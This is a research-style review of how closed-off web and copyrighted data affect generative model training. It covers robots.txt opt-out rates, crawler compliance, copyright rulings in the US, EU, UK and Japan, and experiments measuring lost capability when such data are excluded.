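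When Cai and colleagues repeated SIMS on real pictures, the results got worse. They suggest that small errors grow because each round extrapolates from a model that was itself produced by extrapolation. Their test used only 1,000 images per round, and a more careful choice of ω might have prevented some of the decline.

The paper's own method trains a small classifier on the first model's internal values for real images, then uses it to pick the 1,000 most convincing images from everything collected so far. This kept FID lower than picking at random, partly because the classifier tended to pick the real photographs in the collection.

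### Can the loop teach a model anything new?

Filtering can make rare things common. If one generated face in 10,000 has an eye patch, a judge can select those faces, and the next model, trained on them, will draw eye patches often. Judges can also reward new combinations, such as a familiar animal in a setting where the model has seen only other animals. But if the model never produces a recognisable lute, the judge has no lutes to select. A reward that gives partial credit could in principle guide the model towards a lute step by step, but the knowledge of what a lute looks like would then come from the judge, who must have learned it from real lutes or pictures of them.

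None of the experiments above shows a model learning a subject that was absent from both its real data and its outside signal. Most of them couldn't have detected this, because FID and GenEval test how well a model handles familiar things.

Neon provides the most direct measurement of how much real data a self-training loop can save. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on 30,000 photographs, and with Neon it scored about 1.87, compared with 1.85 for a model trained on all 50,000 without Neon. They conclude that Neon can make up for losing 40% of the training data.

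This is a real but limited saving. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, and the missing 20,000 photographs presumably showed more of the same ten. If they had included every picture of a ship, Neon couldn't have brought the ships back. The photographs also still help when Neon is used, since it lowers FID to 1.38 when the model has trained on the full set. The paper describes the method as "a final layer of polish" for strong existing models.

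Large developers seem to treat generated images similarly. Google's *Imagen 3* report (2024) describes removing AI-generated images from the training data so that the model wouldn't learn their flaws. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set that is about 5% synthetic images, which were made by programs that render text and not by other AI models. Qwen-Image did train on its own output at the end, when people picked the best and worst of several images for each prompt. Microsoft's Lens also went through reinforcement learning after its main training. These developers kept generated images out of main training and used them later, when a judge could pick the better ones.

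A developer who has lost access to photographs can use a self-training loop to recover some of the quality that a larger collection of similar pictures would have given. The loop can't recover subjects that only the closed photographs showed, unless someone who knows those subjects judges the images. Hiring people to judge images is legal and fairly cheap, and a restriction on copying photographs doesn't prevent it. A reward model trained on closed photographs, however, passes on some of what they contain, much as the verifier trained on 60,000 digits did.

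## How much training data has been closed off, and does the closure hold?

Website owners' requests that AI developers not collect their text cover a small share of all web text, but about a quarter of the text on the largest sites. The biggest AI companies' training crawlers mostly obey these requests. But the requests don't affect older copies of the text, which still circulate widely. Courts have done more to make developers pay for pirated or closely reproduced work than to take training data away from them.

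### What enforces each barrier

The most common barrier is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) may fetch. A site owner can bar OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, by naming it in the file and disallowing the whole site. The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled in the publisher Ziff Davis's lawsuit against OpenAI that robots.txt doesn't count as a technical lock under US copyright law.

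To block a crawler, site owners also have to know its name. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic didn't recognise as its own but didn't block ClaudeBot, the crawler it used.

Terms of service can set more detailed conditions, such as allowing research but not commercial use. They are contracts, so an owner has to sue to enforce them, and may lose. In January 2024 a California judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't prohibit the company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out.

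Network providers can refuse to deliver pages to crawlers. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, has offered this blocking on a large scale since July 2025. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes the block as Cloudflare's default, while Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, says Cloudflare asks owners of new domains whether they want it. Liu and Savage (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found that network blocking protects sites better than robots.txt does, though few sites used it at the time. Blocking depends on recognising the crawler, which is hard if the crawler is disguised as an ordinary browser.

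Paywalls and paid interfaces keep text from anyone who hasn't paid or logged in. Reddit and X both began charging for bulk access in 2023. But some news sites send the full article and hide it with code that runs in the reader's browser, so a crawler that doesn't run the code gets the text anyway.

Opt-outs have legal force in the European Union. Companies may copy content they can lawfully access in order to analyse it, unless the owner has reserved that right in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

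### Sites and tokens

Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the largest 2,000 domains from each corpus and randomly sampled 10,000 others, then used an internet archive to follow each site's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a token as restricted if its site completely barred at least one of the AI-related crawlers they tracked.

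By that definition, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora were restricted in mid-2023 and 5 to 7% in April 2024. On the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year, depending on the corpus. For C4 it was about 28%.

Much of this text was closed to some companies and open to others. Among C4's largest domains, sites accounting for 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Many sites had listed only the crawlers they had heard of, so they probably didn't all mean to favour Meta.

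Terms of service were much more restrictive. They limited crawling or AI use for about 43% (±15 percentage points) of C4's tokens and 53% (±30 points) of RefinedWeb's. Most crawlers ignore these terms.

Later studies mostly counted sites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares news sites that a ratings organisation considers reliable with sites that spread misinformation. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* covers the 50 biggest news sites in each of the US and the UK. Lawenda crawled every reachable site that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, had recorded under five European country domains.

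| Study | Date | Sample | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens in three whole corpora | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from the largest domains | 20–33% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million sites, barring GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top thousand sites, barring GPTBot | 25.2% |
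| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | Reputable news sites, barring any AI crawler | nearly 60% |
| BuzzStream | 2025 | About 100 top news sites, barring any training crawler | 79% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries, any AI opt-out | 0.7–3.8% |

The figures vary so much because large, professionally run sites block more often than small ones, and news sites most of all. This also means that the share of tokens blocked can be much higher than the share of sites that block. Suppose a corpus draws on 990 small sites with a million tokens each and ten large ones with 50 million each. If 20 of the small sites and six of the large ones block AI crawlers, 2.6% of the sites are blocking, but they hold 21% of the tokens.

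The 79% for news is therefore weak evidence about the web as a whole, and it doesn't mean that 79% of news sites bar any particular company. BuzzStream found that 75% barred Common Crawl, 62% barred GPTBot and 46% barred Google-Extended, the name site owners use to opt out of training Google's Gemini.

News sites quickly began blocking AI crawlers. Adweek's *Half of Top News Sites Blocked OpenAI's Crawlers in 2023* describes a Reuters Institute study in which 48% of the most widely read news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023. Among the reputable sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied, the share blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only 9.1% of the misinformation sites with a robots.txt file blocked one. A crawler that follows every robots.txt file therefore gets a smaller share of its news from reputable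 sites than it used to.

The closest figure to an updated token count comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who sampled pages from popular sites in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier picked for their educational quality. They found that over 20% of the sampled tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those same pages. Common Crawl already has this high-quality text.

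*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion links to captioned images that overlaps heavily with LAION-5B. Among English-language samples from the 50 domains that supplied the most images, about 60% came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping.

### Who decides to opt out?

A website's opt-out from AI training often comes from its platform's default settings rather than its owner. Lawenda matched each opt-out against the standard files that web platforms write for their customers. Default settings accounted for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, mostly because one shop-building platform includes a line refusing AI training. When a platform opted out by default, 60 to 95% of its sites did so, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch the setting on.

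The amount of closed data could therefore jump if a few large platforms changed their defaults, even if few owners changed their minds. The small shares in the table are also weak evidence of how many owners would object if asked.

These lists slightly understate the opt-out rate, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler tend not to appear in its records. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of reachable sites opted out. Lawenda estimates that the Common Crawl list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

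### GPTBot's disappearing act

The web-hosting company Hostinger reports a much larger change in its *66 billion bot requests analysis*: the share of its customers' sites that GPTBot reached fell from 84% to 12%. The analysis used Hostinger's own logs from 5 million sites, covering six days each in June, August and November 2025. Hostinger attributes the fall largely to site owners blocking training crawlers.

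Blocking alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Notebookcheck reported an earlier Hostinger count in which GPTBot reached 4.4 million of the 5 million sites at the end of August, so nearly all of the fall must have happened within three months. The robots.txt studies show no similarly sudden rise in blocking. In September 2025 only a tenth of the top million sites barred GPTBot, and small sites bar it less often.

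Hostinger's 12% figure is the share of sites that GPTBot visited in one week of November, and it doesn't measure how many sites blocked the crawler. The share would also have dropped if OpenAI had sent GPTBot to fewer sites that week. Common Crawl's crawler reached an average of only 1% of the sites in the same logs, which doesn't mean that the other 99% had blocked it. A block by the host or a network provider could cover many sites at once, but Hostinger doesn't report one.

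### Do the crawlers obey?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers comply with robots.txt on a busy website at Duke University. They put up a series of increasingly strict robots.txt files, each for two weeks. One allowed most crawlers into a single section of the site, and the last barred most of them from everything. A compliant crawler under the full ban should request only the robots.txt file, so they measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that were for that file.

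| Crawler | Operator | Promises to obey | Obeyed the partial ban | Obeyed the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

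Most sites that name an AI crawler ban it from the whole site, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers always obeyed that ban. Liu and Savage had earlier found a similar result in a smaller test. Six of the seven AI crawlers that visited their sites obeyed, as their operators had promised. The exception was Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise.

The percentages for individual crawlers are less certain than they look. A crawler appears in the logs under the name it gives, and Kim and colleagues found signs that some visitors were using other crawlers' names. Some of the "Applebot" traffic that broke the site's rules may therefore not have been Apple's. The test also covered only one site, which some crawlers rarely visited.

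Only 1% of traffic from automated browsers, which usually don't give a crawler's name, obeyed the full ban. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. Robots.txt therefore mostly restrains companies that choose to respect it. Only network blocks and the law limit companies that ignore it or buy their data from someone who does.

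### Copies from before the block

Blocking crawlers doesn't remove the pages they have already collected. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) explains that Common Crawl applies a site's robots.txt only when it visits the site. Its archive goes back to 2008. A page saved in 2019 stays in the archive even if the site blocked the crawler in 2023, and any corpus built from the archive can include that page.

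Robots.txt doesn't require developers to remove text they collected before a site blocked crawling, but they can choose to. For *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss language model, the team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the domains in its training data and removed the blocked material from all the data going back to 2013. If a site no longer had a robots.txt file, the team treated its text as usable.

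Even thorough filtering leaves some of the text in the dataset. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* describes a version of FineWeb-Edu that was filtered in the same way but still contained *New York Times* articles because other sites had republished them. To remove an article completely, a developer would have to recognise its text wherever it appeared.

Paywalled text has also leaked into archives. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations* cites a November 2025 investigation that reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers had received millions of paywalled news articles through Common Crawl, despite publishers' objections.

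The image datasets CommonPool and LAION-5B contain links instead of pictures, so anyone training on them has to download the images again. That should give owners a second chance to refuse, but the usual download tool doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler, so a rule against GPTBot doesn't apply to it. In Lee and colleagues' data, about 48% of the samples with a readable robots.txt file were on sites that completely barred GPTBot, but less than 2% were on sites that barred every unnamed crawler.

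About 23% of the images in the CommonPool samples were no longer available when Lee and colleagues checked. A newcomer who starts from the list of links therefore gets a smaller dataset than a company that downloaded everything in 2022.

Works are hardest to withdraw once a model has trained on them. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that opting out has no effect once a work is in a model's training data. If that model then generates training data for another, no one can trace the original owners. LightGen was trained this way, on images generated by FLUX and DALL-E 3.

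Blocking works much better on future text than on past text. When a newspaper closes its site to crawlers, a developer with a 2023 copy of the web still has most of the articles that were online when the copy was made, but loses those the newspaper publishes after closing the site.

### Keeping search while refusing training

Most sites want search engines to crawl them, and this can give AI products access to their content. Google lets publishers opt out of Gemini training by blocking Google-Extended. According to Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, this doesn't keep their articles out of AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. To keep them out, a publisher would have to block Googlebot, which would also remove its site from Google Search.

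The problem extends beyond Google. *terms.txt* reports that over a third of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify came from bots that serve more than one purpose. OpenAI uses separate crawlers, GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages that a user has asked about. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, an article fetched for a user could end up in its training data even if the site had barred its training crawler.

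Many publishers no longer distinguish between crawlers that collect training data and those that fetch pages for live answers. In BuzzStream's sample, 71% of the news sites also barred at least one live-answer crawler, but only 14% barred all 11 crawlers BuzzStream checked.

### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law has no opt-out for AI training. It allows "fair use" without permission, and judges decide case by case what qualifies. They look in particular at what the copying is for and whether it harms the market for the original.

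In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books as a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

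The settlement required Anthropic to pay for past piracy and remove the pirated copies from its library. It didn't require the company to withdraw a model or license any future training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could still buy a copy of each of those books, scan it and train on it for far less than $3,000 per book.

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same federal court two days later. He also found for the developer, but only because the 13 authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models hurt their sales. He wrote that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing work. The ruling left the books usable for the time being, but any author with better evidence could still challenge the practice. A separate claim, that Meta had shared pirated books with others while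 downloading them, continued.

In February 2025, a Delaware federal court found that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. Ross appealed the ruling, which closed off the data for that kind of use. It may not apply to chatbots, because Ross was building a direct competitor and its tool didn't generate text.

### Opt-outs and memorised songs in the European Union

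The European opt-out has the clearest legal force of any barrier here, but only if it is machine-readable, and the courts are still working out what that means. In Germany, as Lee and colleagues note, robots.txt is legally enforceable except against scientific research. Because of that exception, the photographer Robert Kneschke lost a case against LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-5B. A Hamburg court ruled in September 2024 that LAION had copied his picture for research, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. His picture therefore stayed available to the dataset, even though the terms on the photo agency's website had prohibited automated copying.

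Almost all opt-outs now use robots.txt, which avoids this uncertainty. Lawenda found that robots.txt rules, including a newer line specific to AI training, were the main mechanism in over 93% of cases in every country. Opt-outs on terms pages affected less than 0.1% of sites.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that the exception for data analysis didn't cover song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court counted this memorisation as copying. It ordered OpenAI to stop and pay damages, though OpenAI could appeal.

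The ruling removed nine songs and gave GEMA a stronger position to sell licences for the rest. It placed few limits on training that doesn't lead to memorisation. This matters for anyone planning to make up for lost data by repeating what they have, because repetition makes memorisation more likely.

### A different answer in London

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an illegal copy of its photographs. The judge disagreed because the model's parameters don't store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, about early versions that sometimes reproduced its watermark, and later got permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

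The two courts heard different evidence. GEMA showed that the model could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word, while the London court treated Stable Diffusion as having learned from the photographs without storing them. Experiments suggest that diffusion models can either memorize their training images or learn from them without storing them, depending on the model's size, the number of images and the length of training.

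Getty had also claimed that the training itself was illegal, but dropped this claim because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. The case therefore neither removed Getty's photographs from the training data nor set a price for using them. British law allows copying for data analysis only for non-commercial research, but a company can avoid this limit by training abroad. In 2024 the government proposed a wider exception with an opt-out for copyright holders, like the EU's. After strong opposition from artists, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required only a report on the question.

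The EU has tried to close the same gap. The preamble to the AI Act says that a provider selling a model in the EU should respect opt-outs no matter where it trained the model.

### Japan's broad exception

Since 2019, Japan's Copyright Act has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the work's expression and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The Act gives owners no general right to opt out.

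Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 narrows the training exception somewhat. The exception doesn't cover training a model specifically to reproduce the expression in particular works, and it may not cover bypassing a technical block to take a database that its owner sells, or plans to sell, for analysis. In 2025 three of the country's largest newspapers, the *Yomiuri*, the *Nikkei* and the *Asahi*, sued Perplexity over its use of their articles in answers. Those cases concern live retrieval more than training, so even a win for the newspapers might leave the training exception unchanged.

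### Cases against image, video and music generators

The lawsuits most directly about generated media are in the United States, and by the end of 2025 they had brought about more change through settlements than through judgments.

| Case | Filed | Position at the end of 2025 | Effect on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists v. Stability AI, Midjourney and others (images) | January 2023 | Judge let the main copyright claims proceed in August 2024 | Left open |
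| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney (images) | June 2025 | No ruling on training | Left open |
| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery v. MiniMax (video) | September 2025 | No ruling on training | Left open |
| Record companies v. Udio (music) | June 2024 | Universal and Warner settled | Priced for those two companies |
| Record companies v. Suno (music) | June 2024 | Warner settled | Priced for Warner |

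The film studios' complaints rely heavily on pictures of their characters that the generators produced on request. A developer could respond by filtering its model's output and keep the training data.

The music settlements went further. Udio agreed to build a new service on licensed recordings, and Suno said it would retire its existing models once licensed ones were ready. Three companies own most of the world's commercially important recordings, so a developer of music models can license much of what it needs in a few negotiations. A developer of image models would have to negotiate with millions of photographers and artists.

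## How much ability do models lose when closed data are left out?

Language models lose almost no general ability when developers exclude websites that opt out of AI training. They lose more when trained only on openly licensed text, mostly in common sense, and a Norwegian model trained without copyrighted books and newspapers was noticeably worse at Norwegian. Most of these experiments used small models, which memorize less of their training data, so a large model might lose more. There is much less evidence on image models.

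A fair test trains two models on the same amount of data and changes only which data they see. Comparing models from different developers can't isolate the effect of the data, because the models also differ in design, training methods and amount of computation.

### Leaving out the sites that opt out

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and made a second version without the pages that barred major AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, using the same design and settings. For a third model, they also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens.

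Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, far fewer than any version of the collection contained. The filtered models therefore trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, so the experiment measures the effect of removing particular content but not the effect of having less text.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the ten benchmarks, with averages calculated from the individual scores.

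| Benchmark | All sites | Without opted-out sites | Also without news |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| HellaSwag | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| LAMBADA | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| WinoGrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of all ten | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Average without WinoGrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

The filtered models score slightly higher on average, but only because of WinoGrande, where small models' scores are mostly noise. Without that benchmark, the unfiltered model scores 0.3 points higher than the second model and the same as the third. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

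The loss was larger on Pinocchio, a test of factual knowledge. The model trained without data from opted-out sites did worse on facts taken from tables and lists, and on statements that people had altered to fool language models. The researchers suggest that tables are common in scientific and biomedical documents, and that newspaper articles help a model reject false claims. Publishers of both kinds of text often block crawlers. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

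The filter also removed less than it appears to, because republished copies remained. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article. After filtering, 0.267% did, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. The experiment measures the effect of publishers closing their own sites, which is a much smaller change than their text disappearing from the web.

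### What a model learns from newspapers

Removing the news publishers' data made no measurable difference, even on the Pinocchio benchmark's questions about political claims and facts that change over time. The researchers think republished articles and other sources supplied the same information.

They also wrote a harder test, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on *New York Times* articles. The model trained on all sites got 28.9% right, the one trained without opted-out sites 27.5%, and the one trained without any news sites 27.3%. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so even the model trained on *Times* articles had learned little of what the test covers, and leaving those articles out could not lower its score much.

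Larger models do much better on this test. GPT-4o answered 89.8% of the questions without seeing the articles. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that came from the *Times*, but the small models clearly picked up far less than there was to learn. The researchers list this as a limitation of their study, and it's the main reason not to apply their result directly to commercial models.

More training on open text made up for the loss at this scale. A filtered model of the same size scored 30.2% after 1.7 trillion tokens, higher than the unfiltered model scored after 100 billion. That took 17 times as much computation, and the unfiltered model would presumably have improved with longer training too.

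### Putting medical sites back

The same team then tested how closed sites affect specialised knowledge by adding them back late in training. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, either of filtered text alone or with one group of closed sites mixed in. The medical group included WebMD, Healthline and the JAMA Network, which publishes medical journals.

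| Test | Filtered text only | With news sites | With medical sites | With maths and science sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 61.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| Pinocchio, health and science | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Pinocchio, facts that change | 52.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Reuters-QA (news) | 65.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

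Medical sites raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the Pinocchio medical score by 2.4. The researchers call this a noticeable gap and treat the other differences as noise. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because one of the differences they treat as noise, a 1.3-point gain on changing facts from news sites, is nearly as large as the PubMedQA gain. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, medical sites raised the Pinocchio score by only 0.6 points and slightly lowered the PubMedQA score.

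The medical group was also much bigger than the others, with around 10 billion tokens compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science. Medical text may have helped because there was more of it, rather than because medicine is harder to learn from open sources.

### Training only on openly licensed text

A stricter rule is to train only on works whose copyright has expired or whose owners let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) assembled 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, court decisions, patents, computer code, Wikipedia, American books published before 1929 and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos.

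Many public collections, including FineWeb, have an open licence that covers the collection but not the individual documents, which still belong to their authors. People also repost others' work under licences they have no right to grant, so Kandpal and colleagues left out several well-known sources. For web pages, they searched 52 crawls for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, because a notice sometimes covers only one picture on a page. They also avoided text written by language models, since its legal status is unclear if the models trained on unlicensed work.

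To test the collection, the team trained models of the same design, with 1.7 billion parameters and nearly identical settings, on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. FineWeb is a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, OSCAR is a lightly filtered one, and the Pile is an older mixture of 22 sources. Common Corpus is another attempt at an open collection.

| Training text | Openly licensed | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | Reported average |
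|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | No | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 43.7 |
| OSCAR | No | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 40.9 |
| The Pile | No | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 39.6 |
| Common Pile | Yes | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 40.8 |
| Common Corpus | Yes | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 37.6 |

Models trained on the Common Pile match those trained on FineWeb on ARC and MMLU, which consist of exam-style questions. They trail by 8.3 points on HellaSwag and 7.6 on PIQA, which cover everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found HellaSwag scores depend heavily on tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile contains very little such material.

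These datasets differ in more than licensing. OSCAR also consists of unlicensed web pages, and it scores almost the same as the Common Pile on average. So in this test, careful filtering of web text raised scores about as much as access to unlicensed text did.

### Two rules that remove different text

Restricting the data to openly licensed text lowered HellaSwag scores by over eight points, while removing opted-out sites did not lower them. The two rules remove very different material. Opt-outs come disproportionately from large professional publishers, so removing those sites raised the share of personal blogs in FineWeb-Edu. An open-licence rule excludes most blogs, because few people who write about their garden or their football team attach a licence.

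The rules conflict in places. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, is among the largest sites that the opt-out filter removed, but its users' posts carry a Creative Commons licence and make up 13% of the training mixture that Kandpal and colleagues used. The filter also removed BioMed Central, an open-access publisher whose articles are available through PubMed Central, another source in the Common Pile. A developer can therefore respect the block on crawling and still legally train on some of the medical text whose absence seemed to matter.

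### Comma and its competitors

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a larger model, Comma, which has 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. They compared it with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The second-to-last column shows the average score on all 11 benchmarks, and the last column shows the average without the two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP.

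| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | All 11 | Without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 30.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 40.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| StableLM | 45.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 27.8 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 11.1 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Comma | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |

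Comma has the highest overall average, but only because of its scores on the two programming tests. Without them, it ranks fifth of the six models, about a point behind the top four. Programmers have published a great deal of code under open licences, so the supply of open data for programming is unusually good.

The comparison also favours Comma in one respect, because its team could use filtering and training methods that had improved since the other models were built. The smaller matched test is better evidence about the data, and it also found a strong result on academic knowledge and a weak one on common sense.

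More training on the same open text seems to help Comma with exam questions but do little for its common sense. The team trained a second version for 2 trillion tokens by going through the same mixture twice. Its MMLU score rose from 42.4 to 49.8, ahead of Llama 2 at 45.8, but its HellaSwag score rose only from 62.6 to 64.4, still far behind Llama 2 at 76.2. Common sense presumably improved so little because the mixture lacks the relevant kind of text. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the longer run also used different batch and learning-rate settings.

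The filtered collection is also small. It holds 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, and over a third of that is patents. To reach 1 trillion tokens, the team went through many of the better sources six times and used only a quarter of the patents. Qwen3 8B, a recent model from Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly 80 times as many as the filtered collection holds. It scores 77.0 on MMLU, far above either version of Comma. But it also had 18 times the training tokens of the longer Comma run, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from more text and how much from more computation.

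### Norwegian books and newspapers

The two experiments above are about English, which has an enormous supply of text. A smaller language is a better test of what happens when open text is scarce. Norway's government wanted to work out a compensation scheme for authors, so it asked its National Library to measure how much copyrighted works contribute to a language model. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers.

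de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, report the results. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, one without the books and newspapers that publishers control and one with them. Both trained for 64,000 steps of about 4 million tokens. The model without the protected works went through its 40 billion words about three times, and the other went through 82 billion words about twice.

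The team tested nine skills, each scored out of 100, and added up the scores.

| Skill | Without protected works | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian grammar and idiom | 38.3 | 47.6 |
| Summarising | 32.5 | 41.0 |
| Recognising positive and negative reviews | 69.5 | 77.1 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| Common sense | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 |
| Variety and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 |
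| Translation | 41.6 | 40.2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| Total | 414.0 | 441.8 |

The protected works raised the total by 6.7%. More than 90% of the gain came from the first three skills, which depend mostly on handling the language well. World knowledge rose by only 2.3 points, which is surprising given that the added text included most of the non-fiction ever published in Norwegian.

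However, when the team added 27 billion words of protected Norwegian text, they also added about 15 billion words of other material, mainly foreign-language text and computer code, to keep the proportion of each language constant. Some of the 6.7% may come from that extra material.

### Which works helped?

To separate the effects of different types of text, de la Rosa and colleagues took the model trained without protected works and trained it for another 10,000 steps on one type at a time.

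| Added text | Words (billions) | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and non-fiction books | 20.3 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% |
| Newspapers and all books | 26.1 | +5.2% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.2% |
| All books | 18.1 | +3.2% |
| Translated books | 4.7 | −1.1% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.4% |

Newspapers alone helped nearly as much as all the protected works together had in the first experiment. In the English study, by contrast, removing every news publisher made no difference, probably because English has plenty of other well-edited prose, while in Norwegian, newspapers supply a large part of it.

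These figures probably overstate the value of the text, because some of the improvement may come from the extra 10,000 training steps. The study had no comparison model that trained for the same number of extra steps on ordinary text. Comparisons between types of text are more reliable, since those models all had the same amount of extra training.

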